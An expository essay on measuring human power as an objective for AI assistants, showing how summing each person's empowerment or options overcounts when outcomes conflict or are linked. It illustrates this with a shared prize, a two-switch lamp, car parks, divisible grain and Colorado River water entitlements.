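# Adding up people's options when they cannot all be used together

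## How a person's options are measured and added across people

Some researchers have proposed that AI systems should aim to increase human power, meaning roughly the range of things that people can bring about. Such a system needs a numerical measure of power. The usual method gives each person a score based on how many different outcomes they could reach, then combines the scores into a total.

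Measuring each person's options separately and adding the results can give the wrong total when people's options depend on one another. Suppose ten people are in a room with one prize that any of them could take. Adding up their options counts the prize ten times, though only one person can have it. How serious the error is depends on how each person's options are measured and how the system combines the measurements.

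### Empowerment

The best-known measure of a single agent's options came out of research on artificial creatures. In 2005 three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, looked for a quantity that any animal or robot would do well to increase, whatever its task. They noted that in the board game Othello players do better when they have more moves available, and that sugar around a bacterium, rank among chimpanzees and money in the bank also bring more options. (One chimpanzee's high rank comes at another's expense, but their measure looks at one agent at a time.)

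Klyubin and colleagues took their measure of an agent's options from information theory, where a channel is anything that turns a sent signal into a received one, perhaps with errors. The mutual information between the two signals is the average number of bits the received signal carries about the sent one. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the sent signals can achieve. They treated an agent's actions as the sent signal and its sensor readings some steps later as the received signal, and called the capacity of that channel empowerment. Later work on AI assistance replaces sensor readings with states of the world, so a person's empowerment is the channel capacity, in bits, from their actions to later states of the world.

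A light switch that always works gives a person 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp. If the lamp ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, empowerment drops to about 0.53 bits. If the lamp goes on and off at random regardless of the switch, empowerment is zero. Someone who never touches a working switch still has the full bit, because capacity depends on what a person could do.

In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive this in their survey *Empowerment*. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. With deterministic actions none remains, so only the uncertainty about the result matters. That uncertainty is greatest when all the reachable states are equally likely, and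 a suitable choice of actions can make them so. For n equally likely states, it is log₂ n bits.

A person on a square grid can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. On open floor one move can lead to any of 5 cells, so the person's options measure log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so the person can reach only 3 cells, or 1.58 bits. Two moves on open floor allow 25 sequences but only 13 different end points, which gives 3.70 bits. Salge and colleagues reproduce a map of a 10-by-10 maze from the early work on empowerment, in which the values for five moves range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. These values correspond to 11 reachable cells from the worst position and 46 from the best.

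These figures depend on what the modeller counts as a different outcome and how far ahead the modeller looks. If the grid contains a box that the person can push, standing near it raises empowerment only when the model's description of the world includes the box's position, although the person can do the same things either way. With a horizon of 100 moves, a person in the maze could reach any of its 100 cells from any other, so every position would score log₂ 100, about 6.64 bits.

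### Adding options and adding bits

The logarithm allows independent options to be added. Suppose Ann controls a lamp and, independently, a fan. She has two outcomes for each and four for the pair, so her outcomes multiply while her bits add (1 + 1 = 2). The same holds across people who do not affect each other's outcomes. If Ann can reach 4 outcomes and Bob 8, then 32 combinations are possible, and their bits add to 2 + 3 = 5, which is log₂ 32. Adding the outcomes themselves gives 12, which counts each person's outcomes separately instead of counting the combinations.

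A system would also behave differently under the two totals. If it adds options, one more option counts the same whoever gets it. If it adds bits, the proportional change in each person's options matters, so a second option for somebody who had only one adds a whole bit, while one more for somebody who has 1,000 adds about 0.0014 bits. With bits, doubling Bob's options exactly makes up for halving Ann's.

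Summed individual power is the sum of each person's power in bits, measured separately. In the example of ten people and one prize, each person has two possible outcomes, with the prize and without it, and so has 1 bit. The sum is 10 bits, which corresponds to 1,024 combinations. That would be correct if there were ten prizes, one for each person. With one prize, most of these combinations are outside the joint feasible set, which is the set of combinations that can occur. Adding options instead of bits does not help, because the total of 20 still counts the prize ten times.

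### The case for human power as an objective

The main reason to give an AI system such an objective is that the system then does not need to know what people want. The more familiar approach is to infer a person's goal from their behaviour and then help with it. This fails when the system's model of how people act is wrong, or when the person's real goal is not among the candidates it considers.

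Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"), proposed that an assistant should raise the person's empowerment instead of inferring their goal. In their example of a hallway full of heavy objects, the robot clears a path and leaves the person to choose where to go. They compared the two approaches on a grid where a simulated person in the centre had blocks on all four sides that only the assistant could move. When the assistant inferred the goal from two candidates that included the right one, the person reached it in every trial, in 2.57 steps on average. When neither candidate was right, the success rate fell to 55%, because the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the goal cell. The empowerment-based assistant needed no candidates and succeeded every time, but the person took 4.8 steps. In a study with real users steering a simulated lunar lander, an assistant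 using a rough proxy for empowerment (how varied the reachable states were) also raised the success rate. The evidence therefore favours empowerment where goals are hard to guess, though it is slower, and inference where the list of goals is short and correct.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that, with a long enough horizon, empowerment gives a lower bound on the (squared) reward a person obtains on average. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach any state and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Real goals surely are not spread evenly, so the theorem supports the general idea better than it supports any particular application. The approach has since been applied to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that writes the predictable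 parts of a program and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

All of this concerns one person at a time. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out in *When Empowerment Disempowers* that earlier work on empowerment-based assistance assumed a single person in isolation, while the homes and hospitals that might use such assistants have several people in them.

### Heitzig and Potham's metric

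Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have developed a version for whole populations. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which first appeared in August 2025, sets out the basic formulas. A revised paper a year later, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives most of them from explicit axioms. Besides wanting AI to be helpful, they worry that AI systems will disempower people, suddenly or gradually. They also argue that nobody can reliably infer a person's goals from their behaviour, partly because the goals keep changing. Their system therefore does not estimate anyone's actual goal. It needs a list of possible goals and a model of how a person would act if they had each one.

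The lowest of the metric's three layers is goal-attainment capability, C, which each person has for each possible goal. A goal is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they wanted. C is 1 if the world is already in such a state and 0 if everything ends without reaching one. Otherwise, it is the expected value of C one step later, times a discount factor slightly below 1. C is thus a discounted probability of success. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps has a C of about 0.97. The probability also depends on what other people do. Their goals are also unknown, so the system averages over the goals they might have, which affects C for a prize that several people might want.

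Individual power, I, combines one person's capabilities over all possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

A person's options are measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of a sum over goals. Each term is the probability with which the person can attain that goal, raised to a power ζ (zeta) greater than 1. Someone who can attain any of k goals for sure has log₂ k bits, the same as their empowerment in a deterministic world. The exponent matters when success is uncertain. A person who can choose between two sure outcomes has 1 bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different results between them, can get each result with probability one half. That would also be worth 1 bit if ζ were 1, but at ζ = 2 it is worth log₂(4 × ¼), which is 0. Heitzig and Potham want this preference for reliability, and they favour ζ = 2 because pure chance then has the negative of the value of full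 control. Someone who can pick any of four final outcomes has 2 bits, and someone for whom chance picks among the four has −2. (If the list of goals also includes the state the person is already in, as their axioms require, a person's bits cannot fall below zero.) The logarithm follows from a further axiom, that a person's bits should add up when they play two unconnected games at once.

Because C rests on a model of how people actually choose, more options do not always mean more power. If a person makes more mistakes as the menu grows, I rises with the number of options up to a point and then falls, whereas plain empowerment would keep rising. With ζ = 2 and a moderate error rate (a rationality parameter of 3 in the model), the best menu has about 19 options.

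The top layer combines the people. Aggregate power, P, is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula favours the less powerful. At ξ = 1 each person contributes one divided by their effective number of goals. Somebody with a single option adds 1 to the sum, somebody with 1,024 options adds about 0.001, and the minus sign means that a smaller sum is better. Two people with 4 bits between them show how P differs from the simpler totals:

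| How the 4 bits divide | Sum of options | Sum of bits | P at ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 4 and 0 | 17 | 4 | −0.09 |

A system that adds options would give everything to one person. For one that adds bits, every split would be equally good, and one that uses P would split the bits evenly. Heitzig and Potham chose this form for P to keep the system from concentrating power in a few hands, and because they regard a person's last real choice as something close to a right. At ξ = 1, cutting one person from two options to one outweighs any gain to a single other person who also started with two, but raising two such people above four options each is enough to compensate. With a larger ξ, the loss outweighs any gains to a larger group (up to three others at ξ = 2, seven at ξ = 3). With ξ close to zero, P ranks situations for a fixed group almost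 exactly as the plain sum of bits does.

P is hard to read as an amount of power because each additional person adds a positive term to the sum, which lowers P however capable that person is. Ten people with 1 bit each have a P of about −2.3. The paper suggests reading P as disempowerment with the sign reversed, and it makes most sense for comparing situations that involve the same people. The paper then combines P over time and over uncertain futures, and the system favours actions that raise the long-term result but does not always take the highest-scoring one. The 2025 experiment used a small grid with one robot and one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without information about where the person wanted to go. Because the grid had only one person, the experiment did not test the step from I to P,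 which combines results across people.

So P depends only on each person's I, though it is not a plain sum of these figures. If everyone's I is the same in two situations, P is the same too, even if people can all use their options at once in one situation but not in the other.

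## Why the sum can count combinations that cannot happen

The sum for ten people is 10 bits whether they have one prize between them or one each. The two cases differ in which combinations of outcomes can occur, so a check on the sum has to start by listing those combinations.

### Reachable and guaranteed options

A profile is a list giving one outcome for each person, such as "Ann has the prize, Bob does not". F stands for the joint feasible set, the profiles that can occur. Suppose a prize lies on a table between Ann and Bob, and each of them can reach for it or leave it. If both reach, a coin toss decides who gets it. With two outcomes for each person, there are four lists to consider:

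| Ann | Bob | Can it occur? |
|---|---|---|
| has the prize | does not | Yes, if only Ann reaches |
| does not | has the prize | Yes, if only Bob reaches |
| does not | does not | Yes, if neither reaches |
| has the prize | has the prize | No |

F therefore has three members.

The reachable options of person i, written R_i, are the outcomes that the person has in at least one feasible profile. Ann has the prize in one feasible profile and goes without it in the other two, so she has 2 reachable options. A reachable outcome may still depend on how others act. For example, Ann can be sure of the prize only if Bob leaves it alone.

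A person's guaranteed options, S_i, are the outcomes that person can bring about whatever the others do. Ann can guarantee that she goes without the prize, because she can choose not to reach for it. She cannot guarantee that she gets it, because Bob may also reach and win the toss. She therefore has 1 guaranteed option, and so does Bob.

Measured in bits, Ann's and Bob's reachable options add up to 1 + 1 = 2, and their guaranteed options add up to 0 + 0 = 0. Joint power is the base-2 logarithm of the number of feasible profiles. Ann and Bob have three, so their joint power is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The overcount is the sum of their individual powers minus their joint power. If reachable options measure each person's power, the overcount is 2 − 1.585 = 0.415 bits.

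Social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, has long had a version of guaranteed options called alpha-effectivity, which Pauly (1999) adopts in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*. A group is alpha-effective for a set of results if it can guarantee that the result falls in that set. S_i applies this idea to one person and that person's own outcome.

An outcome can be as simple as who holds the prize or as detailed as a whole history. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a form of empowerment that lets a person react to events as they unfold. In the paper's deterministic examples, this empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories, so options can be counted in bits for histories as well as for end states.

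### Joint power lies between two sums

For any number of people, with |F| standing for the number of members of F,

Σ log₂ |S_i| ≤ log₂ |F| ≤ Σ log₂ |R_i|

Joint power is at least the sum of guaranteed bits and at most the sum of reachable bits. Both bounds have short proofs.

The right-hand half of the inequality holds because each person's entry in a feasible profile is, by definition, one of that person's reachable options. Every feasible profile is therefore among the lists formed by choosing one reachable option for each person. There are |R_1| × |R_2| × … × |R_n| such lists, so F cannot have more members than that. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The two sides are equal only if every such list can occur.

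To prove the left-hand half, let each person choose one of their guaranteed options and do whatever guarantees it. Each guarantee holds whatever the others do, so all of them hold together, and the result is a feasible profile containing every chosen option. Different choices give different profiles, because at least one person's entry changes, so F has at least |S_1| × |S_2| × … × |S_n| members. Some people may have no guaranteed options, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so an empty S_i counts as 0 bits. The proof still works in this case, because those people can do anything while the others make their choices, and the others' choices still lead to different profiles.

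The key step of the second proof is a basic principle of coalition logic, a formal language for what groups can enforce. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) calls this principle superadditivity. If one group can force the result into a set X, and a separate group can force it into a set Y, then the two together can force it into the overlap of X and Y. Another principle, liveness, says that no group can force an impossible result, so the overlap cannot be empty.

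The proof assumes that people can always carry out their separate actions together. Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, call this the independence of agents and argue that it is too strong as a general rule. They describe some actions as conditionally available, meaning that a person can take them only if others do not do certain things at the same moment. The assumption does hold in one of their examples, where Adam and Bob are in a sealed laboratory with a gas leak and have two gas masks between them. Each man can put on a mask whatever the other does, and all four combinations of who survives can occur.

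With only one mask, the case has the same structure as the prize. Either man can put on the mask, but they cannot both do it. If someone listed "put on the mask" among both men's actions and concluded that both could guarantee their survival, the guaranteed bits would add up to 2 while the joint power is only 1.585 bits, and the lower bound would fail. The bound holds if actions are described as attempts. Both men can reach for the mask, but only one gets it, so neither can guarantee his survival.

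### When the two sums agree

If nobody can affect anyone else's outcome, each person can guarantee every outcome they can reach. This makes R_i and S_i the same set for each person, so the two sums are equal and joint power must equal both. For example, if Ann and Bob each control only their own lamp, their total is 2 bits by all three measures.

*Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, by Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, gives a small example in which the sums begin to differ as two agents come within reach of each other. The agents stand on a line of cells, and each can step left, step right or stay. They cannot share a cell. If one tries to step into a cell that the other is not leaving, or if they try to swap places, neither moves.

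With two empty cells between them, the agents cannot collide in a single step. Each can reach 3 cells for certain and all 9 combinations can occur, so the sum of guaranteed options, the sum of reachable options and joint power are all log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits. When the agents stand side by side, the one on the left can always stay put or step left, but it can step right only if its neighbour also moves right. The same holds in mirror image for the neighbour, so each agent has 3 reachable cells but only 2 guaranteed ones. Of the 9 combinations, two would put both agents in one cell and another would make them swap places. The remaining 6 give a joint power of log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits, which Capdepuy and colleagues report as the most information the two agents' actions can carry about the result when the agents coordinate. The guaranteed options add up to 2 bits and the reachable ones to 3.17.

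The sum of reachable bits can also equal joint power when nobody has any control over their own outcome. Suppose Ann's switch works Bob's lamp and Bob's switch works Ann's. All four profiles can occur, so joint power and the sum are both 2 bits, yet neither person can guarantee anything about their own lamp. A person's reachable options include outcomes that depend on what other people do, and here each lamp depends entirely on the other person's switch. An overcount of zero therefore shows only that all the combinations are possible.

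### How the overcount grows

With one prize and n people, each person still has 2 reachable options, so the sum is n bits. But either one of the n people has the prize or nobody does, so there are only n + 1 feasible profiles, which makes joint power log₂(n + 1) bits.

| People | Sum of reachable bits | Joint power | Overcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.46 | 6.54 |
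| 100 | 100 | 6.66 | 93.34 |

With ten people the sum counts 1,024 combinations, of which 11 can occur. An eleventh person adds a whole bit to the sum but only about 0.13 bits to joint power, because the newcomer brings one new profile, the one in which they get the prize. The guaranteed options still add up to 0 bits, however many people there are. (These figures assume that nobody can divide the prize and that nobody is sure to reach it first; either change would alter S_i or F, though the bounds would hold.)

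The overcount cannot exceed the combined power of everyone except the most powerful person. F must contain at least one profile for each option that person can reach, so joint power is at least as large as theirs. For ten people with 1 bit each, the limit is 9 bits, and the overcount in the prize example is 6.54 bits.

### One lamp, two switches

Ann stands at the bottom of a staircase and Bob at the top, each beside a switch for the same lamp. Flipping either switch changes the lamp, and each person cares only whether it is on. The lamp is either on for both of them or off for both, so only two profiles are feasible. Each person can reach both states, so the sum is 2 bits, while joint power is 1 bit.

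The lamp's overcount of 1 bit is larger than the prize's and is the largest possible. If ten people each had a switch, their powers would sum to 10 bits, but their joint power would be 1 bit. The sum can overcount even when goods are not rivalrous, meaning that one person's use does not take them away from others. For example, if Ann has light, so does Bob. The sum counts too much whenever people's outcomes are tied together, and the lamp ties them more tightly than the prize does.

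Neither Ann nor Bob has any guaranteed options, because each can undo whatever the other does by flipping their own switch. This is the structure of the game Matching Pennies, in which two players each show a coin and the result depends on whether the coins match. Neither player can force a match or a mismatch alone, as Wang points out, but together they can force either. The guaranteed bits add up to 0, so the bounds allow joint power to be anything from 0 to 2 bits, and we have to count the profiles to find that it is 1 bit.

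Collective decisions often work like the lamp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) uses the 1957 Treaty of Rome as its running example. Under that treaty, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. An act proposed by the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. No country could pass or block an act alone, since the others always had at least 13 votes. But each could see an act pass or fail, depending on how the others voted. If the outcome for each country is whether the act passes, each has 1 reachable bit and 0 guaranteed bits. The reachable bits add up to 6, but the countries' joint power is 1 bit.

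The same vote gives no overcount if each country's outcome is how it voted. Each country can then guarantee either of its options, all 64 combinations can occur, and every way of counting gives 6 bits. The lamp's overcount also disappears if Ann's outcome is the position of her own switch, but if people care about the light, counting switch positions does not measure what they care about. The encyclopedia entry notes that no level of description is right or wrong in advance, so anyone who quotes an overcount has to say what they count as a person's outcome.

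### A door that needs two keys

In all these cases the sum of reachable bits is an overestimate, as the proof requires. But a measure of a person's power need not be based on R_i. To measure what Ann can do, a modeller has to assume something about Bob, and the simplest assumption is that he does nothing.

Suppose a strongroom door opens only if Ann and Bob turn their keys together. The door can be open or shut, so their joint power is 1 bit. If Bob does nothing, the door stays shut whatever Ann does, so she has 1 option, which is 0 bits. Bob likewise has 0 bits if Ann does nothing. The sum is 0 bits, which is 1 bit too small. If the modeller instead assumes that the other person turns their key, each person alone decides whether the door opens, so each has 1 bit. The sum is then 2 bits, which is 1 bit too large.

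The table below compares the three assumptions for two people. "Inactive" means that the other person does not reach, flip or turn anything.

| | Others act suitably (R_i) | Others inactive | Whatever others do (S_i) | Joint power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prize | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Lamp with two switches | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Door with two keys | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Counting each person's options as if everyone else were inactive gives too high a total when people can get in each other's way and too low a total when they need each other's help. We know the direction of the error only for the R_i and S_i columns. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, where they calculate empowerment for simulated groups, including a pair of pendulums joined by a tendon and a flock of 125. They measure how sensitive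 each agent's future is to its own actions when everybody's actions are zero, and each agent then picks its next action as if the others did nothing. Their calculation treats other agents' possible actions as noise that lowers an agent's empowerment. The approximation is reasonable for bodies that push and pull on one another. But it would miss the joint control entirely in a smooth version of the door, where the opening is the product of how far the two people turn their keys, because turning one key slightly changes nothing while the other is at zero.

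### What other people are likely to do

A realistic measure would use some estimate of how others behave, instead of assuming that they help perfectly or do nothing. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, does this with a measure based on rewards instead of options. In its example of a team project, one member does best by their own standards if the teammates carry out the member's every wish, which corresponds to R_i, and worst if the teammates try to sabotage the member, which corresponds to S_i. Between these extremes, each teammate follows their own strategy. A player's POWER (the capitals mark the technical term) is the best reward the player can expect against the strategies the others are using, averaged over the goals the player might have.

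In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. The sum of all the players' POWER is never less than c, and it equals c exactly when every player is already making the best reply to the others (a Nash equilibrium). Suppose two beginners play chess, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The best play would easily beat either beginner, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2, although their rewards in any actual game add up to 0. The sum is too high because each player's POWER is calculated as if the opponent will keep making the same mistakes, and both players cannot win the same game.

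Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that, by this measure, people have more total power the worse they all play. TurnTrout replied that the result reflects something real about exploitable opponents. They can both be right, because POWER correctly describes what each player could do if only that player changed, while the objection applies to adding these figures and treating the total as an amount the group has.

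Averaging over other people's possible goals, as Heitzig and Potham's metric does, can also make the sum too small. Suppose that each of the ten people around the prize is as likely to want it as to be content without it, that everyone who wants it reaches, and that a fair draw picks the winner from those who reach. Somebody who wants the prize then gets it about one time in five, while somebody content without it can always go without. With no discount for delay and the exponent ζ set to 2, each person has log₂(1 + 0.2²), or about 0.06 bits. The ten together have 0.57 bits, roughly a sixth of their joint power of 3.46 bits. Much of the shortfall comes from the exponent's penalty on uncertain success, but with ζ close to 1 the sum would still be only about 2.6 bits. With two people and ζ close to 1, the sum is about 1.61 bits, slightly more than their joint power of 1.585 bits.

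The sum counts the prize ten times if it adds up the options each person could reach, or if it uses a measure that assumes the others do nothing. If the measure assumes the others will compete, the sum does not count the prize ten times and may understate the group's power. In general, whether the sum is too high or too low depends on what the measure of each person's options assumes about everyone else.

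## Claims on one resource and opportunities that go to the first taker

The prize on the table is an extreme case, since if one person takes it, nothing is left for anyone else. People can divide up a field or a river, and a car park can hold many cars before it is full. For goods like these, the overcount depends on how much there is, how many people may claim it, and whether anyone has claimed it yet.

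### Rivalry and congestion

A sandwich is rivalrous, because if one person eats it nobody else can, but a radio broadcast is not. Many goods become rivalrous only once enough people use them, which economists call congestion. From then on, each extra user leaves the others worse off.

In a car park with 3 spaces, each driver either has a space or does not. With up to three drivers, every combination can occur, so the sum of their reachable options in bits equals their joint power. With four drivers, one of the 16 combinations is impossible, because they cannot all park. With ten drivers, there is 1 way for nobody to park, 10 ways for one driver to park, 45 for two and 120 for three. That makes 176 possible combinations, or 7.46 bits of joint power, while the drivers' individual options sum to 10 bits.

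| Drivers | Sum of reachable bits | Joint power | Overcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.91 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.70 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.46 | 2.54 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.40 | 9.60 |

Congestion often slows people down instead of turning them away. Suppose a road carries three cars at full speed, and a fourth makes every car late. Ten people can each stay at home, arrive on time or arrive late, so the sum is 10 log₂ 3, or 15.85 bits. But who drives determines who is late, so only 1,024 profiles are feasible and joint power is 10 bits. On a road wide enough for all ten, nobody would be late, and the sum and joint power would both be 10 bits. Narrowing the road therefore raises the sum by 5.85 bits, because arriving late counts as an extra option, but leaves joint power unchanged. Neither measure reflects the worse traffic, because both count outcomes whether or not anyone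 wants them.

### A resource that people can divide

Suppose ten people share 10 sacks of grain, and each can claim any whole number of sacks from 0 to 10. Each person has 11 reachable options, or 3.46 bits, so the sum over all ten people is 34.6 bits.

We can count the feasible profiles by lining up the 10 units in a row and placing 10 dividers among them. The first person gets the units before the first divider, the second person gets those between the first and second dividers, and so on. Units after the last divider stay unclaimed. Each division matches exactly one arrangement of these 20 objects, so the number of divisions is the number of ways to choose 10 of the 20 places for the dividers. This is C(20,10), or 184,756, which gives a joint power of 17.5 bits. The sum corresponds to about 26 billion combinations, of which roughly one in 140,000 can occur.

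The overcount here is 17.1 bits, compared with 6.54 for a single prize that nobody can divide. Measuring the same grain in 100 smaller units raises it to 21.2 bits, but however small the units, it never exceeds log₂ 10!, or 21.8 bits. This is the limit because, if ten people each name a share at random between nothing and everything, the chance that the shares add up to no more than the whole is 1 in 10!, or 1 in 3,628,800. The sum and joint power both grow without limit as the units shrink, so for something continuous, such as water, the overcount is the only one of the three figures that does not depend on an arbitrary choice of unit, provided the unit is small.

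Extra supply reduces the overcount quickly. If each person can still claim at most 10 units, 100 units would cover every claim, so the overcount would be zero. With only 50 units it is 0.94 bits, because slightly more than half of the combinations of claims add up to 50 or less.

The options people can guarantee depend on the rule for settling clashes. Suppose one unit is set aside for each of the ten people, and anyone may take units that others leave. All 184,756 divisions can still occur, and each person is guaranteed the choice of taking no units or one, so the guaranteed options add up to 10 bits. If people instead choose in a fixed order, the first can guarantee any amount from 0 to 10, while the others can guarantee only that they go without, so the guaranteed options add up to 3.46 bits. The sum of reachable bits is 34.6 under both rules. If each person could use only the unit set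 aside for them, that sum would fall to 10 bits and match joint power. This would remove the overcount but reduce joint power by 7.5 bits.

### Claims that nobody can undo

Some opportunities go to the first taker and then close for everyone else. Suppose a village has one free plot of land with 16 possible uses, and any of ten people may claim it. Each person can end up without the plot or with it in one of its 16 uses, so each has 17 reachable options. The sum of their individual powers is 10 log₂ 17, or 40.9 bits. There are 10 × 16 feasible profiles in which somebody has the plot and one in which nobody does, so their joint power is log₂ 161, or 7.3 bits.

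Now one person claims the plot and cannot give it back. The claimant can still choose among 16 uses, which is 4 bits, and the other nine people have no choice left. If the claimant then builds something permanent, the claimant has no choice left either.

| | Plot free | After the claim | After building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of reachable bits | 40.9 | 4 | 0 |
| Joint power | 7.3 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum of guaranteed bits | 0 | 4 | 0 |

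The first column assumes that a draw decides between people who claim at the same moment, so nobody can be sure of getting the plot. After the claim, nobody's outcome depends on anyone else, so all three figures are equal.

The claim lowers the sum by 36.9 bits but joint power by only 3.3. Nearly all of the fall in the sum comes from the nine people who lost 4.09 bits each, although at most one of them could have had the plot. The group lost the choice of who would have the plot, worth log₂ 10 or 3.32 bits, and the option of leaving it free, worth about 0.01.

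The sum therefore depends heavily on when it is measured. Imagine two such villages, one where the plot is free and one where somebody claimed it yesterday. The sum is ten times as high in the first village, while joint power is less than twice as high. If somebody in the first village claims the plot tomorrow, the difference disappears. A system that maximises the sum would have a reason to keep the plot unclaimed.

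When claims expire, taking turns can remove the overcount, but only if people care about whether they get a turn and not about when. Suppose the claim to the plot expires every year and the plot can pass to someone else. Only one villager can hold it in any given year, but over ten years any group of the ten could each have a turn. If a person's outcome is whether they ever had a turn, all 1,024 combinations are possible and there is no overcount. If the outcome is which years they had it, the sum is 100 bits and joint power is 34.6 bits, so the overcount returns.

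### More rights than water in the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in seven US states, as well as farms and cities in Mexico. Two agreements allocate more water than the river now carries.

Seven states signed the Colorado River Compact in 1922. Its text, printed in the Colorado Revised Statutes as *Colorado River compact*, divides the region into an Upper Basin (mainly Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (mainly Arizona, California and Nevada). Article III gives each basin the use of 7.5 million acre-feet a year "in perpetuity". An acre-foot, about 1,233 cubic metres, is enough water to cover one acre to a depth of one foot. The Lower Basin may increase its use by another million acre-feet a year. Article 10 of the 1944 *Treaty Relative To The Utilization Of Waters Of Colorado And Tijuana Rivers* guarantees Mexico 1.5 million a year.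 These entitlements add up to 16.5 million acre-feet a year, not counting the Lower Basin's extra million.

The negotiators who divided the Colorado River in 1922 assumed an average flow of 16.4 million acre-feet a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of the Colorado River* (2026). The river actually averaged about 14.6 million from 1906 to 2024, and 12.4 million from 2000 to 2024. *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), by the Colorado River Research Group, a group of university researchers and water experts, gives an average of 10.3 million for the last seven years, measured near the boundary between the river's upper and lower basins.

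A simple model shows the overcount. Suppose the Upper Basin, the Lower Basin and Mexico can each take any multiple of half a million acre-feet, from nothing up to their entitlement. The two basins have 16 options each and Mexico has 4. Adding these in bits gives 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 bits, or 1,024 combinations, but some of these would need more water than the river carries.

| Yearly flow (million acre-feet) | Impossible combinations, of 1,024 | Overcount in bits |
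|---|---|---|
| 16.4 (assumed in 1922) | 1 | 0.001 |
| 14.6 (1906–2024) | 20 | 0.03 |
| 12.4 (2000–2024) | 130 | 0.20 |
| 10.3 (last seven years) | 290 | 0.48 |

The entitlements exceed the recent flow by 60%, yet the overcount is less than half a bit because the count weights every combination equally, including those in which a whole basin takes almost nothing. Farms and cities want amounts near the top of their range, where most of the impossible combinations lie. The overcount in bits is therefore a poor guide to how severe a shortage is, even when the count of feasible combinations is right.

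The model also leaves out the reservoirs, which let people use more water than the river carries for as long as the stored water lasts. The Congressional Research Service reports that even after conservation efforts, consumption was 13.3 million acre-feet in 2024, while flows averaged about 11.9 million from 2021 to 2024. The two largest reservoirs, Lake Mead and Lake Powell, reached record lows in the summer of 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

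Part of the problem is hard to see because some rights go unused. In December 2020, Native American tribes in the basin held rights to divert about 3.4 million acre-feet a year, but earlier studies found that they were using just over half of that. Eleven tribes also have claims that nobody has yet quantified. A tribe's water usually comes out of the share of the state it is in, so if the tribes used more, other people in those states would have less. Adding the tribes' options to everyone else's would count the tribes' unused water twice.

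### Whose claim gives way

Western US water law settles most conflicts by the rule "first in time, first in right". Whoever first put the water to use keeps the right to it, and in a dry year the most recent users lose their water first. The order is fixed, as in the grain example, but it is set by dates instead of a queue. The earliest user can count on the water whatever the others do, while the newest gets it only if enough is left.

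In June 1922 the US Supreme Court ruled that this priority held across state lines, even if there was not enough water for everyone. According to the Colorado Springs Gazette, the ruling pushed the negotiators to resume talks that November. The Upper Basin states had particular reason to worry because dams planned downstream would let the Lower Basin use the water first and so acquire a lasting right to it (Water Education Foundation, 2014). Like the free plot, the water would go to the first taker, and the Upper Basin was likely to come second. The Compact ended this race by reserving half of the water it divided for the Upper Basin, whether or not anyone there was ready to use it. It left existing rights untouched, and under Article X, rights established by the Compact survive even if all the states agree to end it.

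Within the Lower Basin, Congress set the shares in 1928 at 4.4 million acre-feet for California, 2.8 million for Arizona and 0.3 million for Nevada. California later argued that its earlier use gave it a prior claim over Arizona's share. In *Arizona v. California* (1963) the Supreme Court rejected the argument, because Congress had already fixed the shares. But the Court's 1964 decree restored priority for years with too little water for the full 7.5 million acre-feet. In those years, the federal government must satisfy rights that already existed when the Compact took effect, in order of their dates. Arizona then needed Congress to fund the Central Arizona Project, a canal to Phoenix and Tucson. Congress approved it in 1968 on condition that in a shortage California's 4.4 million acre-feet would come before the canal's supply.

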